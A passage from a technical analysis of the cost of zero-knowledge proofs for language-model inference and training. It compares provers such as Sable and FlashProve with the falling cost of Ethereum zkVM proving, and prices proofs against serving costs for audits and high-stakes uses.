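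Mixture-of-experts models do worse because skipping most of the weights doesn't reduce the work on attention. Qwen3-30B-A3B does about 290 multiply-adds per lookup at 4,096 tokens, while Qwen2.5-32B does about 1,240.

### What would bring the factor below 10

FP8 prefill is a more realistic baseline than peak speed. Against that baseline, an overhead factor below 10 for Qwen2.5-32B would mean proving 4,096 tokens in less than 4.6 seconds. The next table starts from Sable's measured time and applies one change after another, assuming that the server's efficiency stays the same as the model grows.

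| Change, added to those above | Factor against FP8 prefill |
|---|---|
| Sable as measured | 200 |
| Code as fast as Solberg's estimate | 82 |
| Many sequences per proof, to share the work on the weights | 79 |
| Model four times as wide | 20 |
| Half as many committed values, lookups and equation terms | 10 |
| Half the time for each of them | 5 |

For one sequence of 16,384 tokens, the last two factors would be about 17 and 8. A very wide dense model could therefore get below a factor of 10 without a new kind of proof, but only if several improvements work together. At Sable's present width, the last two steps would have to reduce overhead eightfold instead of fourfold.

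Developers could reduce the number of committed values by changing the model. Solberg suggests sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. If every layer used a window of 1,024 tokens, a 16,384-token sequence would need about 17 million values per token instead of 37 million. Combining rounding steps would also help, but could reduce accuracy.

Lowering the time per value is harder. Encoding and hashing take about 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds per value in Sable's final passes, a sixth of the time per value in the cost model. The rest of that time goes to work such as opening the commitments, packing the data and rebuilding the witness. Even if the prover avoided all that other work and encoded and hashed each value only once, encoding and hashing would take about 3 seconds for 4,096 tokens. That would leave about 1.5 of the allowed 4.6 seconds for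 lookups and sumchecks, which take more than ten times that long in the cost model.

The encoding and hashing would therefore have to become faster too. Sable stores many 8-bit values as 31-bit field elements, so packing them more tightly could in principle shrink the data to about a quarter of its size. Binius, a proof system over fields built from single bits, can commit to small values compactly. But addition in these fields has no carries, so the simple sumcheck for integer matrix products no longer works. Encoding could also run on tensor cores, as it does in TensorZKP.

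## What do general-purpose proof machines show about cost trends?

The floor estimate above is based on a single AI prover, and published results for AI provers in general are few and hard to compare. Zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs) have a better record. They prove arbitrary programs compiled to an ordinary instruction set, usually the open RISC-V design. Several companies have competed to prove Ethereum blocks with zkVMs, and because they all work on the same task and publish their times, the fall in cost is easier to follow.

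### How a zkVM proves a program

The prover runs the program and records every instruction with its inputs and outputs. This record is called the trace. A program that stores 5 in memory, loads it, adds 2, stores the result and loads it again has a trace of five steps:

| Step | Instruction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | store at address 8 | 5 |
| 2 | load from address 8 | 5 |
| 3 | add 2 | 7 |
| 4 | store at address 8 | 7 |
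| 5 | load from address 8 | 7 |

Each instruction has its own constraints. For the addition, the output minus both inputs must be zero, as in 7 − 5 − 2 = 0. *MUXProofs* (Di, Xia and colleagues) describes the standard approach as checking the constraints of the whole instruction set at every step, even though each step executes only one instruction, so the work per step grows with the number of instructions the machine supports. Many newer zkVMs avoid this by giving each type of instruction its own circuit, so an addition takes up space only in the addition circuit. Lookup arguments, which zkVM developers call buses, connect the circuits. In *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026), the Ethereum Foundation asks teams to document these circuits and buses precisely enough for outsiders to review them.

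Constraints on single steps can't show that step 5 loaded the right value, because that value comes from step 4. The prover therefore keeps a record of each memory value in the form (address, value, time). Every access reads the latest record for its address and writes a new one:

- Step 1 reads (8, 0, 0), the initial record, and writes (8, 5, 1).
- Step 2 reads (8, 5, 1) and writes (8, 5, 2).
- Step 4 reads (8, 5, 2) and writes (8, 7, 4).
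- Step 5 reads (8, 7, 4) and writes (8, 7, 5).

The last record is the final state of memory. To make step 5 load 5, a prover would need an unread record with that value, but steps 2 and 4 have already read the only two. If it loaded 5 anyway, the records written would no longer match the records read, and a sum of fractions like LogUp's would expose the mismatch. The prover also shows that every record was written before the step that reads it. Many zkVMs check the processor's registers in the same way, so even an addition involves several of these checks.

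Ethereum programs often call the hash function Keccak, and each call takes thousands of instructions. zkVMs speed up the proving of such operations with precompiles, special circuits that prove the whole operation at once. The program calls a precompile as if it were a single instruction.

The code around these special operations can also contain errors. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a flaw that their AI auditor found in a library for the zkVM OpenVM. The library checks pairings, a type of elliptic-curve equation. It accepted a value from the prover without properly verifying it, so a dishonest prover could make any false equation of this type pass the check. The flaw was not in the proof system itself, and OpenVM 1.6.0 fixed it.

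A long trace doesn't fit in one proof, so the prover cuts it into segments, proves them separately, often on different GPUs, and merges the proofs by recursion.

### The price of an Ethereum block

a16z crypto's *Building Jolt*, which introduced the zkVM Jolt, puts the historical overhead of zkVMs at about eight orders of magnitude over ordinary execution, and Jolt's at just under six. The latest version of Jolt proves more than 2 million processor cycles per second on a laptop's CPU, according to The Quantum Insider's *a16z Crypto Rebuilds Jolt Proof System With Post-Quantum Security And Faster Performance*. If one core runs 3 billion instructions per second, at about one per cycle, proving now takes around 1,500 times as long as ordinary execution, a little over three orders of magnitude.

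Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, and real-time proving means finishing a block's proof within that time. In May 2025, Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube* reported doing this for over 93% of blocks. It used 200 RTX 4090 gaming GPUs, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. The table continues the series with figures from Unchained for the first Airbender; FXStreet's *Pico Prism proves 99.6% of ETH blocks in real time* (2025); Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs*; CryptoSlate for early 2026; Sun's *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (2026) for OpenVM; and EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* for Airbender Prime. The last column is the number of GPUs multiplied by the proving time.

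| Date | System | GPUs | Time per block | GPU-seconds per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | 200 RTX 4090 | average 10.3 s | 2,060 |
| Mid-2025 | Airbender | 1 | under 35 s | under 35 |
| Sep 2025 | Pico Prism | 64 RTX 5090 | 99.6% within 12 s | up to 768 |
| Late 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | 16 RTX 5090 | 99.7% within 12 s | up to 192 |
| Early 2026 | typical figure | 12 | average about 7 s | 84 |
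| Jul 2026 | OpenVM 2.0 | 16 RTX 5090 | average 3.9 s | 62 |
| Jul 2026 | OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 4 RTX 5090 | average 5.0 s | 20 |
| Oct 2026 | Airbender Prime | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 99% within 10 s | up to 10 |

At an assumed rental price of 50 cents per GPU-hour, the cost of proving a block fell from 29 cents in May 2025 to about 0.3 cents with OpenVM 2.1. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that cost fell 45-fold by December 2025, while proving time dropped from 16 minutes to 16 seconds.

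The hardware also became much cheaper to buy. BlockEden.xyz's *Cysic Venus Open-Sources the ZK Proving Stack Making Ethereum Real-Time Verification Economical* (2026) prices a cluster of 160 to 200 RTX 4090s at $300,000 to $400,000, while Sun's four GPUs fit in one workstation. In 2025, RISC Zero projected a time of 9.25 seconds for a cluster costing about $120,000.

Ethproofs, a site that tracks these proofs, is moving from measuring cost in dollars to measuring it in energy, which it calculates from the number of GPUs, their rated power and the proving time. By that formula, the 200 RTX 4090s, at 450 watts each, used about 258 watt-hours per block. Four RTX 5090s, at 575 watts each, use 3.2 watt-hours, about one-eightieth as much. *The Hunt*, an analysis of unusually slow blocks, notes that the teams report their own proving times to Ethproofs.

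The number of RTX 5090s needed for real-time proving fell from 64 to 4 in ten months, halving every two and a half months. That rate overstates how fast the underlying technology improved. In mid-2025, Airbender already used less than 35 GPU-seconds per block, while other systems used 600 to 1,920 (50 to 160 GPUs for 12 seconds). Much of the other systems' later progress was therefore catching up with a design that already existed.

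Large clusters also waste GPU time. OpenVM 2.1 takes an average of 2.4 seconds per block on 16 GPUs, which is 38 GPU-seconds, almost twice as many as on four GPUs. Part of the fall in the last column therefore comes from using fewer GPUs at once.

Airbender's own progress is a better guide. Its proving time on one GPU fell over 16 months from just under 35 seconds to at most 10 for nearly all blocks, a factor of about 3.5. If its average time is half its 99th percentile, as with OpenVM on four GPUs, the factor is closer to 7. These factors imply that proving time halved every six to nine months, though a faster GPU probably accounts for some of the gain.

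Sun recommends OpenVM 2.0 for production, but the newer 2.1 only as a preview. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* reports that OpenVM has made more than 36,000 proofs in a trial on the Ethereum test network Sepolia. Each proof took six to seven seconds, with eight GPUs for each of two client programs. Validators on Sepolia still execute the blocks themselves.

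### What made the provers faster

Small fields and hash-based commitments account for some of the largest gains. Nexus reports that its third zkVM is about 1,000 times faster than its earlier versions, which used Nova-style folding. The new version also has faster memory checking and a redesigned machine, so the switch to Stwo, a hash-based prover over a small field, accounts for only part of the gain. ZKsync's Airbender also combines hash-based proofs with a 31-bit field.

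Succinct credits a new proof system for Hypercube's improvement of up to five times over its predecessor. The system is built on multilinear polynomials, the type that sumcheck uses. According to an audit by zkSecurity, OpenVM 2.0 combines sumcheck with LogUp and a compact hash-based commitment called WHIR. These methods are closely related to those in Sable.

OpenVM 2.1 is about 1.7 times as fast as 2.0 on 16 GPUs, mostly because it runs the program faster before proving it. It now translates RISC-V code into C and compiles that for the host processor. An AI prover has much less to gain from faster execution, because a GPU already runs the model quickly.

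Two systems announced in autumn 2026 are also designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The latest version of Jolt replaces elliptic curves with lattice-based commitments, which doubled its speed on a laptop CPU. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* reports that memory use fell from about 300 to 200 bytes per cycle, and that a companion paper will add zero-knowledge.

The other is Microsoft's Magnetar, which Srinath Setty, one of Nova's inventors, presented in *Proof-based general-purpose computing with Magnetar* (2026). It supports standard programming languages, and Microsoft describes its speed gains as major. That description gives no speed or baseline, so it isn't enough to place Magnetar in the Ethereum series.

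### Security levels that turned out lower

Some of the early results assumed more security than had been proven. In a hash-based proof, the verifier checks random positions of the encoded data. When the encoding doubles the size of the data, theorems show that a cheating prover has at most about a 0.71 chance of passing each check. Many teams relied on conjectures that put the chance near 0.5. Reducing the chance of passing every check to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 200 positions at 0.71 but only 100 at 0.5, so the conjectures allowed much smaller proofs.

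Researchers then disproved some of the conjectures. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* explains that some settings in the unproven range are unsafe, and that deciding whether the rest are safe is as hard as a known problem about error-correcting codes. Kadianakis warns that a system advertised at 100 bits of security might have only 80. Starknet's comparison lists five zkVMs from 2025 at 96 to 100 bits, so losing 20 bits would leave little margin for a blockchain that holds hundreds of billions of dollars.

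Correcting the assumption mainly makes proofs larger. leanEthereum's leanVM, a small zkVM for combining signatures, handles 1,345 signatures per second with a 176 KiB proof under the conjecture, and 1,319 with a 338 KiB proof under proven security. That is only 2% slower, so the correction probably changes the series of proving times very little. The correction can add more work in a system that uses recursion, because a larger proof takes longer to verify inside another proof.

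In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025) set a target of 128 bits of security for real-time proving, with 100 bits acceptable at first and proofs under 300 KiB. Kadianakis later required the security to be provable and set deadlines of May 2026 for 100 bits and the end of 2026 for 128. OpenVM 2.1 meets the 100-bit level with proofs under 300 kB. According to the Ethereum Foundation (2026), as of August 2026 deployed systems still reached their 128-bit target only if the conjectures held.

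Sable's published speed doesn't seem to benefit from the optimistic conjectures. Solberg's chance of 0.72 per position is close to the proven figure. With a chance of 0.5, the proof would need only about half of its 153 positions.

### Why a zkVM can't prove a language model directly

The Ethereum series covers programs made of ordinary instructions, and a language model needs far too many of them. a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* puts an Ethereum block at hundreds of millions of RISC-V cycles. Multiplying two numbers from memory and adding the result to a total takes about four instructions: two loads, a multiplication and an addition. At that rate, processing one token with Qwen2.5-32B takes about 130 billion instructions, about the same number as several hundred Ethereum blocks.

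ZKsync gives Airbender's speed as 9.7 million cycles per second on one RTX 4090. For the 1.33 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds in a 4,096-token pass, again assuming one instruction per cycle, proving would take

(4 × 1.33 × 10¹⁴) ÷ (9.7 × 10⁶ per second) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁷ s

or about 21 months. Sable does it in 92.5 seconds, which is almost 600,000 times faster, though on a newer GPU. Keeping more numbers in registers would avoid some of the loads, but even two instructions per multiply-add would take over ten months.

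This is because a zkVM has to account for every instruction. The latest version of Jolt uses 200 bytes of prover memory per cycle, so four instructions take 800 bytes. Sumcheck lets Sable commit to only one 4-byte value for about every 1,600 multiply-adds.

A zkVM could include a sumcheck-based precompile for matrix products. It would also need efficient circuits for softmax and rounding, because a model applies them billions of times. The result would be a specialized AI prover with a small general-purpose processor attached. That processor could handle irregular parts of the work, such as turning text into tokens or checking sampled pieces of a training run.

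The techniques behind the zkVM gains carry over to AI proofs much better than the speeds do. Small fields, hash-based commitments, careful GPU programming and recursion all work there, but Sable and FlashProve already use the first three, so those gains can't be counted again in a forecast. The 40- to 64-fold improvement from zkLLM to Sable over about two and a half years, which includes gains from better hardware, equals a halving every five to six months. This is close to the upper end of Airbender's rate and much slower than the fall in GPU counts.

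Neither rate will necessarily continue. Airbender's gains don't show how much waste remains in AI provers, and under Solberg's cost model, better code could speed up Sable by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.5. If costs halved every six months, AI provers would reach that limit in four to eight months. Further gains would have to come from new protocols, different models or faster hardware.

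## What does a proof cost next to serving the same tokens?

At late-2026 speeds and GPU rental prices, proving a million tokens in batches or long sequences costs about $6 to $19 in GPU time. Serving the same tokens costs the provider between 7 cents and a little over a dollar.

### Dollars per million tokens

Solberg prices the RTX PRO 6000 at $2.50 per hour, so a 4,096-token proof through Qwen2.5-32B costs

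92.5 s ÷ 3,600 × $2.50 = $0.064

or 6.4 cents. Proving four such sequences together costs 4.4 cents each, and one sequence of 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents.

Actual rents vary by seller. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 per hour in an index of transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists one marketplace's prices as $2.73 for an H100 and $2.19 for an RTX PRO 6000. On overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, the typical price for the workstation version of the RTX PRO 6000 was $1.46 in mid-November. The last column below uses $2.74 to $3.53 for the H100 and $1.46 to $2.19 for the RTX PRO 6000, and assumes that the workstation version is equally fast.

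| Prover and job | GPU-hours per million tokens | At $2.50 per hour | At autumn 2026 rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, 24 requests of 1,024 | 2.5 | $6.20 | $6.80–8.80 |
| FlashProve, one request of 1,024 | 16.0 | $39.90 | $43.70–56.30 |
| Attestable, one sequence of 16K | 5.2 | $13.10 | $14.40–18.50 |
| Sable, one sequence of 4,096 | 6.3 | $15.70 | $9.10–13.70 |
| Sable, four sequences of 4,096 | 4.3 | $10.70 | $6.20–9.40 |
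| Sable, one sequence of 16,384 | 6.7 | $16.80 | $9.80–14.80 |

FlashProve's one-off commitment to the weights adds only about $1.80 for the whole model.

The table counts every token in the prompt and the reply, but FlashProve by default checks only one generated token per 1,024-token window. At $2.74 per hour, each checked token costs 0.7 cents, or about $7,000 per million. Checking every token of a 300-token reply this way would cost $2.12. Sable's single proof for a reply of that length costs about 6 cents, though for a smaller model. FlashProve's optional check of a whole reply presumably costs about the same per window as the default.

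### What serving costs the provider

Dividing a GPU's hourly rent by the number of tokens it processes in an hour gives a rough serving cost per token. By Solberg's figures, a request with a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply takes 1.4 GPU-seconds when served in batches of 32. Processing the prompt (prefill) takes 0.46 GPU-seconds, or about 0.11 milliseconds per input token. The remaining 0.94 GPU-seconds go to generating the reply, at about 1.8 milliseconds per output token.

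Larger systems can produce output tokens at lower cost. For models such as DeepSeek-V3, vLLM's developers report that their serving program handles 26,200 input tokens and 10,100 output tokens per second per GPU on Nvidia's GB200. They report 2,200 output tokens on the older H200. For the GB200, the table uses the late-November price of the similar B200, $9.52 per hour, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). For the H200, it uses Mills's price of $3.62 per hour.

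| Model and hardware | Cost per million input tokens | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, RTX PRO 6000 at $2.19 | $0.07 | $1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, H100s at $2.74 | $0.07–0.10 | — |
| DeepSeek-V3 type, GB200 at $9.52 | $0.10 | $0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 type, H200 at $3.62 | — | $0.46 |

The Maverick row comes from FlashProve's overhead factors of 72 and 94. All of these costs assume busy GPUs.

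Customers pay more than this, because a provider's prices also have to cover idle GPUs, staff and profit. The cost of a proof is therefore a smaller multiple of the customer's price than of the provider's cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider charged $0.25 per million input tokens and $1 per million output tokens for Maverick. A proof at $6.84 per million tokens would then cost about 27 times the input price and 7 times the output price, but still at least 72 times the provider's input cost.

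### Long prompts, long replies and full batches

Serving a reply token takes far more GPU time than serving a prompt token, but proving either takes about the same amount. The overhead of proving is therefore highest for long prompts with short replies. The next table compares three requests that each need the same 92.5-second Sable proof. The last column divides the proof's cost, at $2.50 per hour, by the length of the reply.

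| Prompt and reply | Serving time, batch of 32 | Overhead factor | Overhead factor if served alone | Proof cost per million reply tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 97 tokens | 0.63 s | 150 | 22 | $660 |
| 2,048 and 2,049 tokens | 4.0 s | 23 | 1.1 | $31 |
| 500 and 3,597 tokens | 6.7 s | 14 | 0.65 | $18 |

For a model that writes out long reasoning, proving a reply costs about 14 times as much as serving it. Proving would take less GPU time than generating the reply if the server handled only one such request at a time, but busy providers run full batches.

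Larger batches raise the overhead factor further. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) compares two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which generated 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests but only 804 with five. If both runs used the same amount of hardware, an output token cost 61 times less in the busy run, while a proof would have cost the same. Each user got 32 tokens per second in the busy run instead of 161, so a service that sells fast replies needs smaller batches, which raise its serving costs and lower its overhead factor.

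Caching has a similar effect. AI agents resend the same growing context with each request, and the server can reuse what it computed for the earlier tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now dominate serving traffic. In its benchmark, with contexts of up to a million tokens, the server can reuse over 95% of this earlier work. If 95% of the 4,000-token prompt above were cached, serving the request would take only 0.2 seconds and the factor would rise from 150 to about 460. A single proof at the end of a session could in principle cover all its turns, but Sable's statement covers only one prompt and one reply.

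Very long contexts also cost more to prove per token. By the earlier formula, Sable would need about 38 times as many committed values per token for a million-token sequence as for one of 16,384 tokens. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of values, proving the million-token sequence would cost around $560 at $2.19 per hour, and would require a GPU with far more memory than Sable's.

### Would a faster server change the economics?

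FlashProve's factor of 72 depends on how well its developers tuned the ordinary server they compared it with. The factor implies the server spent 3.1 GPU-seconds on 24,576 tokens. For a model with 16.2 billion active parameters, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds per GPU-second, or 13% of an H100's peak. At the heaviest load, where the factor was 94, the server reached about 17% of peak.

Better tuning could probably make Maverick's server faster. Doubleword's *Throughputmaxxing* reached 2.2 times the original speed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by changing how the model ran across its GPUs. A similar gain for Maverick's server would raise FlashProve's factor from 72 to about 160. This is only a rough guide, because Doubleword measured output tokens on a different model, while FlashProve's factor compares proving with prefill.

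This objection matters most to a provider that wants to prove everything, because the factor determines how many proving GPUs it needs for each serving GPU. It matters less to a customer who needs one proof, because a faster server makes the reply cheaper but the proof still costs 0.7 cents.

Some pessimistic assessments are out of date. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models and thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, a figure based on zkLLM. FlashProve has since proved a 400-billion-parameter model with a much smaller slowdown, even after doubling that slowdown to allow for a better server.

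### When the proof arrives

Sable and FlashProve prove a reply after the server has finished it, so the user gets the text without extra delay but has to wait for the proof. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds to make, about 11 seconds to download at 100 megabits per second, and 19 seconds to check, so the user can rely on the reply about two minutes after receiving it. For 16,384 tokens, the wait is nearly eight minutes.

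With FlashProve, a customer can pay more to get a proof sooner. Proving one request alone takes 58.8 seconds and costs 4.5 cents at $2.74 per hour. In a batch of 24, each proof costs 0.7 cents but takes about 223 seconds, plus the time it takes to fill the batch. Checking the proof adds about 20 seconds in either case.

These times assume that a GPU is free to start proving. One H100 can prove about 9,300 FlashProve windows per day, and if requests arrive faster than that, the queue keeps growing. If customers can wait until morning, a provider could run the proofs at night, when fewer people use its servers.

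An audit or a billing dispute can usually wait that long. Someone approving a large payment could wait two minutes, but a person in a live chat will have read the reply and moved on. If an agent had to check a proof before each of 20 steps, a two-minute wait each time would add 40 minutes to the task. A late proof can still reveal that an attacker has tampered with a server, but only after users have received the first false replies.

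### Proving every reply

Proving every reply is too expensive for most services. A service that handled a billion tokens per day, most of them in prompts, would need about 1.5 H100s to serve a model like Maverick at FlashProve's baseline speed. It would need another 104 H100s to prove those tokens, which would cost about $6,800 per day. The ratio of proving cost to serving cost is lower for long reasoning replies, but even 14 times the serving cost is hard to justify for ordinary chat.

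Weaker checks take much less compute. *VeriLLM* (2025) has other parties rerun parts of the computation at random positions, which takes about 1% as much compute as inference. This works only if at least one of those parties is honest and has the weights, so it can't be used for most closed models. noze points out that hardware attestation is already available, though on the H100 it does not protect against sophisticated physical attacks.

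Pal and colleagues suggest another method for users who already encrypt their prompts. The user hides three extra tokens in the prompt and checks the model's output for them against known values. The provider cannot see which tokens are the test, so it cannot run the right model on only those tokens. The test adds almost no overhead, but encrypted inference is slow. Their fastest version runs about 15 times as fast as zkLLM, a smaller speedup than Sable's, although the models and hardware differ.

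### Proving important replies

Proofs are already affordable when a decision is worth much more than a few cents. Suppose a bank uses Qwen2.5-32B to assess 10,000 loan applications per day, with 4,096 tokens each. At $2.19 per GPU-hour, proving all of them would cost about $560 per day and take eleven GPUs. Proving them in groups of four would cut this to about $385 and eight GPUs. The bank could group them because it may see all the prompts. The proofs would show that the agreed model made each assessment, but not that the assessment was right.

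Closed models are harder because Sable can't be used on them and FlashProve's short context and default check are poorly suited to a long assessment. Song's FlashProve-Next works with the model the provider serves, but takes 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. That is almost five times as long as Sable takes for a model about 50 times as large.

### Proving replies for an audit

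Audits are the most practical use today, because an auditor can choose a limited number of replies and wait for the proofs. Constantin reports that Anthropic wants outside evaluators to be able to confirm they are testing the model customers get. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that current methods can feasibly prove which version of a model is running and that such proofs are commercially useful.

For 1,000 test prompts of 4,096 tokens, Sable's proofs would cost about $56. FlashProve could prove one token in each of 1,000 shorter prompts for about $7, using 2.6 hours on one H100. The auditor would need almost six hours on one CPU thread to check those proofs.

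The provider can wait to make a proof until an auditor asks for one. Sable's integer model always gives the same result, so the provider can store the tokens, the settings and the client's random number, and recreate the computation later. The tokens of a 4,096-token request take up about 16 kB, compared with 135 MiB for the proof. VeriLLM similarly uses zero-knowledge proofs only for disputes that rerunning the computation cannot settle.

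To be ready for such requests, a provider has to serve Sable's integer model, which is slower. For a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token reply, this adds about one GPU-second per reply, while a proof takes about 104. If auditors ask for proofs of fewer than one reply in a hundred, the slower serving uses more GPU time in total than the proofs do.

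## What does it cost to prove a training step?

A proof of inference shows that a reply came from a committed model, but not how that model was trained. To prove the training, a prover has to prove each training step, which consists of a forward pass on a batch of data, a backward pass and an update to the weights.

### What a training proof adds

The forward pass is the same computation as a single pass over a finished reply, so an inference prover can already prove it. The backward pass adds two matrix products for each product C = AB in the forward pass. Both use a matrix G that measures how each entry of C affects the error.

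In the earlier 2 by 2 example, A has rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and B has rows (1, 5) and (2, 3). Suppose G has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2). Writing Aᵀ for A with its rows and columns swapped, the two products are:

- for the weights, AᵀG, with rows (2, 6) and (1, 8)
- for the layer's inputs, GBᵀ, with rows (1, 2) and (10, 6)

Sumcheck can prove both in the same way as the forward product. Swapping a matrix's rows and columns needs no separate proof, because the polynomial for Aᵀ is the polynomial for A with its two variables exchanged.

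An activation function needs a second lookup table for its derivative. Softmax needs no new exponentials, because its backward pass reuses the attention weights. For example, a token might give two earlier tokens the attention weights 0.75 and 0.25, with gradients of 4 and 0 for these weights. The backward pass then subtracts the weighted average of 3 from each gradient and multiplies the results by the attention weights, which gives 0.75 and −0.75. But the prover has to round and commit to a gradient like these for every attention score, so a training proof would probably commit to two or three times as many values per token as an inference proof. Training without a proof also takes three times as many operations as a forward pass, so a well-designed training prover might have an overhead factor similar to that of an inference prover.

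After the backward pass, the optimizer changes the weights. The usual choice for language models, AdamW, stores two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients g and one of their squares. With the settings that Akgül and colleagues use, they are

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.95v + 0.05g²

The weight then moves by the learning rate times m/√v, with both averages corrected for having started at zero. AdamW also shrinks each weight slightly at every step. Suppose the first two gradients for a weight are 0.2 and 0.1. Ignoring the shrinking, the weight first moves by the full learning rate and then by 0.94 of it. If a dishonest trainer reset the averages to zero between the two steps, the second move would be only 0.73 of the learning rate. The fingerprints that link one step to the next must therefore cover both averages as well as the weights.

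The proof also has to show that the batch came from the declared data, or a trainer could prove correct steps on undeclared data. In Akgül and colleagues' system, the prover shows that each example belongs to a committed dataset. Hiding which examples it used adds about 6% to the proving time.

### Systems that prove training steps

| System | Model | Weights it trains | Batch | Hardware | Proving time |
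|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 8 layers, 10M parameters | all | 64 samples | GPU | under 1 s per step |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | all | — | — | about 15 min per step |
| VeriDP | up to 11.2M parameters | all | any | one CPU core | 0.34–8.5 s per sample |
| VeriLoRA | 3B to 13B parameters | low-rank additions | one sample | one A100 | 122–249 s per step, plus 156–554 s for commitments |
| VFT | size not reported | low-rank additions | 64, at 2,048 tokens each | 2–4 GPUs with 80 GB | 16.8–31.2 s per step |

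The early systems proved steps for small networks. *zkDL* (2023) combines the proofs for different samples, layers and training steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which lets the trainer continue for any number of steps. *zkLLMPoT* reports that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove each step for the image network VGG-11. Kaizen is probably slower than zkDL partly because it also merges each step's proof into one proof for the whole run so far.

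*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves training designed to protect privacy. The trainer limits the size of each sample's gradient and adds random noise to the total, so that the model reveals little about any one person. VeriDP proves that the trainer did both at every step, and that it didn't try many random seeds to find convenient noise. Because the prover has to treat each sample's gradient separately, proving time grows in proportion to the batch size. At 8.5 seconds per sample, a batch of 64 would take about nine minutes. Xia and colleagues measured overhead factors of 92 and 143 for VeriDP, but on models with only 17 and 513 parameters.

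VeriLoRA was the first of these systems to reach models with billions of parameters. Liao, Wang and colleagues described it in *zkLoRA* (2025) and published it under its current name in *VeriLoRA* (2026). It proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, but the update only subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, with no stored averages.

The 122 to 249 seconds usually quoted for VeriLoRA exclude the time spent on commitments. Liao and colleagues report that commitments add 156 seconds for the 3-billion-parameter model and 554 for OPT-13B, for totals of 278 and 803 seconds. The prover has to repeat these commitments at every step because they cover intermediate values, which change each time.

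The overhead factor for VeriLoRA is also uncertain. The published figure is about a thousand. Xia and colleagues ran the prover on a 7-billion-parameter model and found much higher factors:

| Tokens | Proving time | Overhead factor | Plain time this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38 s | 5,000 | 7.6 ms |
| 512 | 76 s | 9,000 | 8.5 ms |
| 2,048 | 253 s | 11,100 | 23 ms |

The implied times for a training step without a proof are too short for the whole model. Low-rank fine-tuning skips most of the weight gradients, so it takes about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. For 2,048 tokens, that is about 5.7 × 10¹³ operations, which would take an A100 at least 0.18 seconds at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second. If the 253-second proof covers the whole model, proving takes at most about 1,400 times as long as the step itself, which is close to the published figure.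 If the proof covers a single layer, as in Xia and colleagues' test of zkLLM, the factor of 11,100 could be right, but proving the whole step would take more than two hours.

VeriLoRA doesn't show what a late-2026 prover could do, because it uses the same kind of elliptic-curve commitment and lookup argument as zkLLM. Lookups take 27% to 39% of its proving time, and some of them are avoidable. VeriLoRA uses lookups to prove that one matrix is another with its rows and columns swapped, and to prove products of matching entries, but sumcheck can handle both without a table.

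VFT, the system by Akgül and colleagues, is the only one of the five that proves AdamW updates to a language model, but its reported times are hard to interpret. A batch of 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens contains 131,072 tokens, so 16.8 seconds on four GPUs would be about 0.5 milliseconds of GPU time per token. Sable takes 22.6 milliseconds per token to prove inference alone. Unless VFT's base model is very small, its proof must cover fewer tokens or less of the computation.

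The proving time also rises steeply with the size of the adapters, which suggests that VFT proves less than a full step. An adapter's rank sets how many numbers it contains. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the matrix. Doubling the rank should therefore hardly lengthen a proof that covers the whole model, but it raises VFT's proving time by 86%, from 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. Akgül and colleagues also describe a step as a few million constraints, whereas a single layer of that width produces 8.4 million output values for 2,048 tokens. So VFT's figures are weak evidence for the cost of proving a complete fine-tuning step.

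### Why low-rank figures don't carry over to pretraining

Low-rank fine-tuning trains small adapters and leaves the base weights fixed, so the prover can reuse one commitment to the base weights at every step and skip most of the weight gradients. The optimizer also keeps averages only for the adapters.

Pretraining changes all the weights, so for each one the prover has to account for a gradient, two averages and an update, and then commit to the new value. In Xia and colleagues' November 2026 table of representative systems, only VeriDP proves updates to all of a model's weights, and its largest model has 11.2 million parameters. Akgül and colleagues tried updates to parts of the full weight matrices but consider full-parameter fine-tuning too computationally demanding to prove in practice.

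### Spreading the new weights over a batch

The work of committing to new weights depends on the model's size, not on the number of tokens in the step. The prover must commit once per step, because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced.

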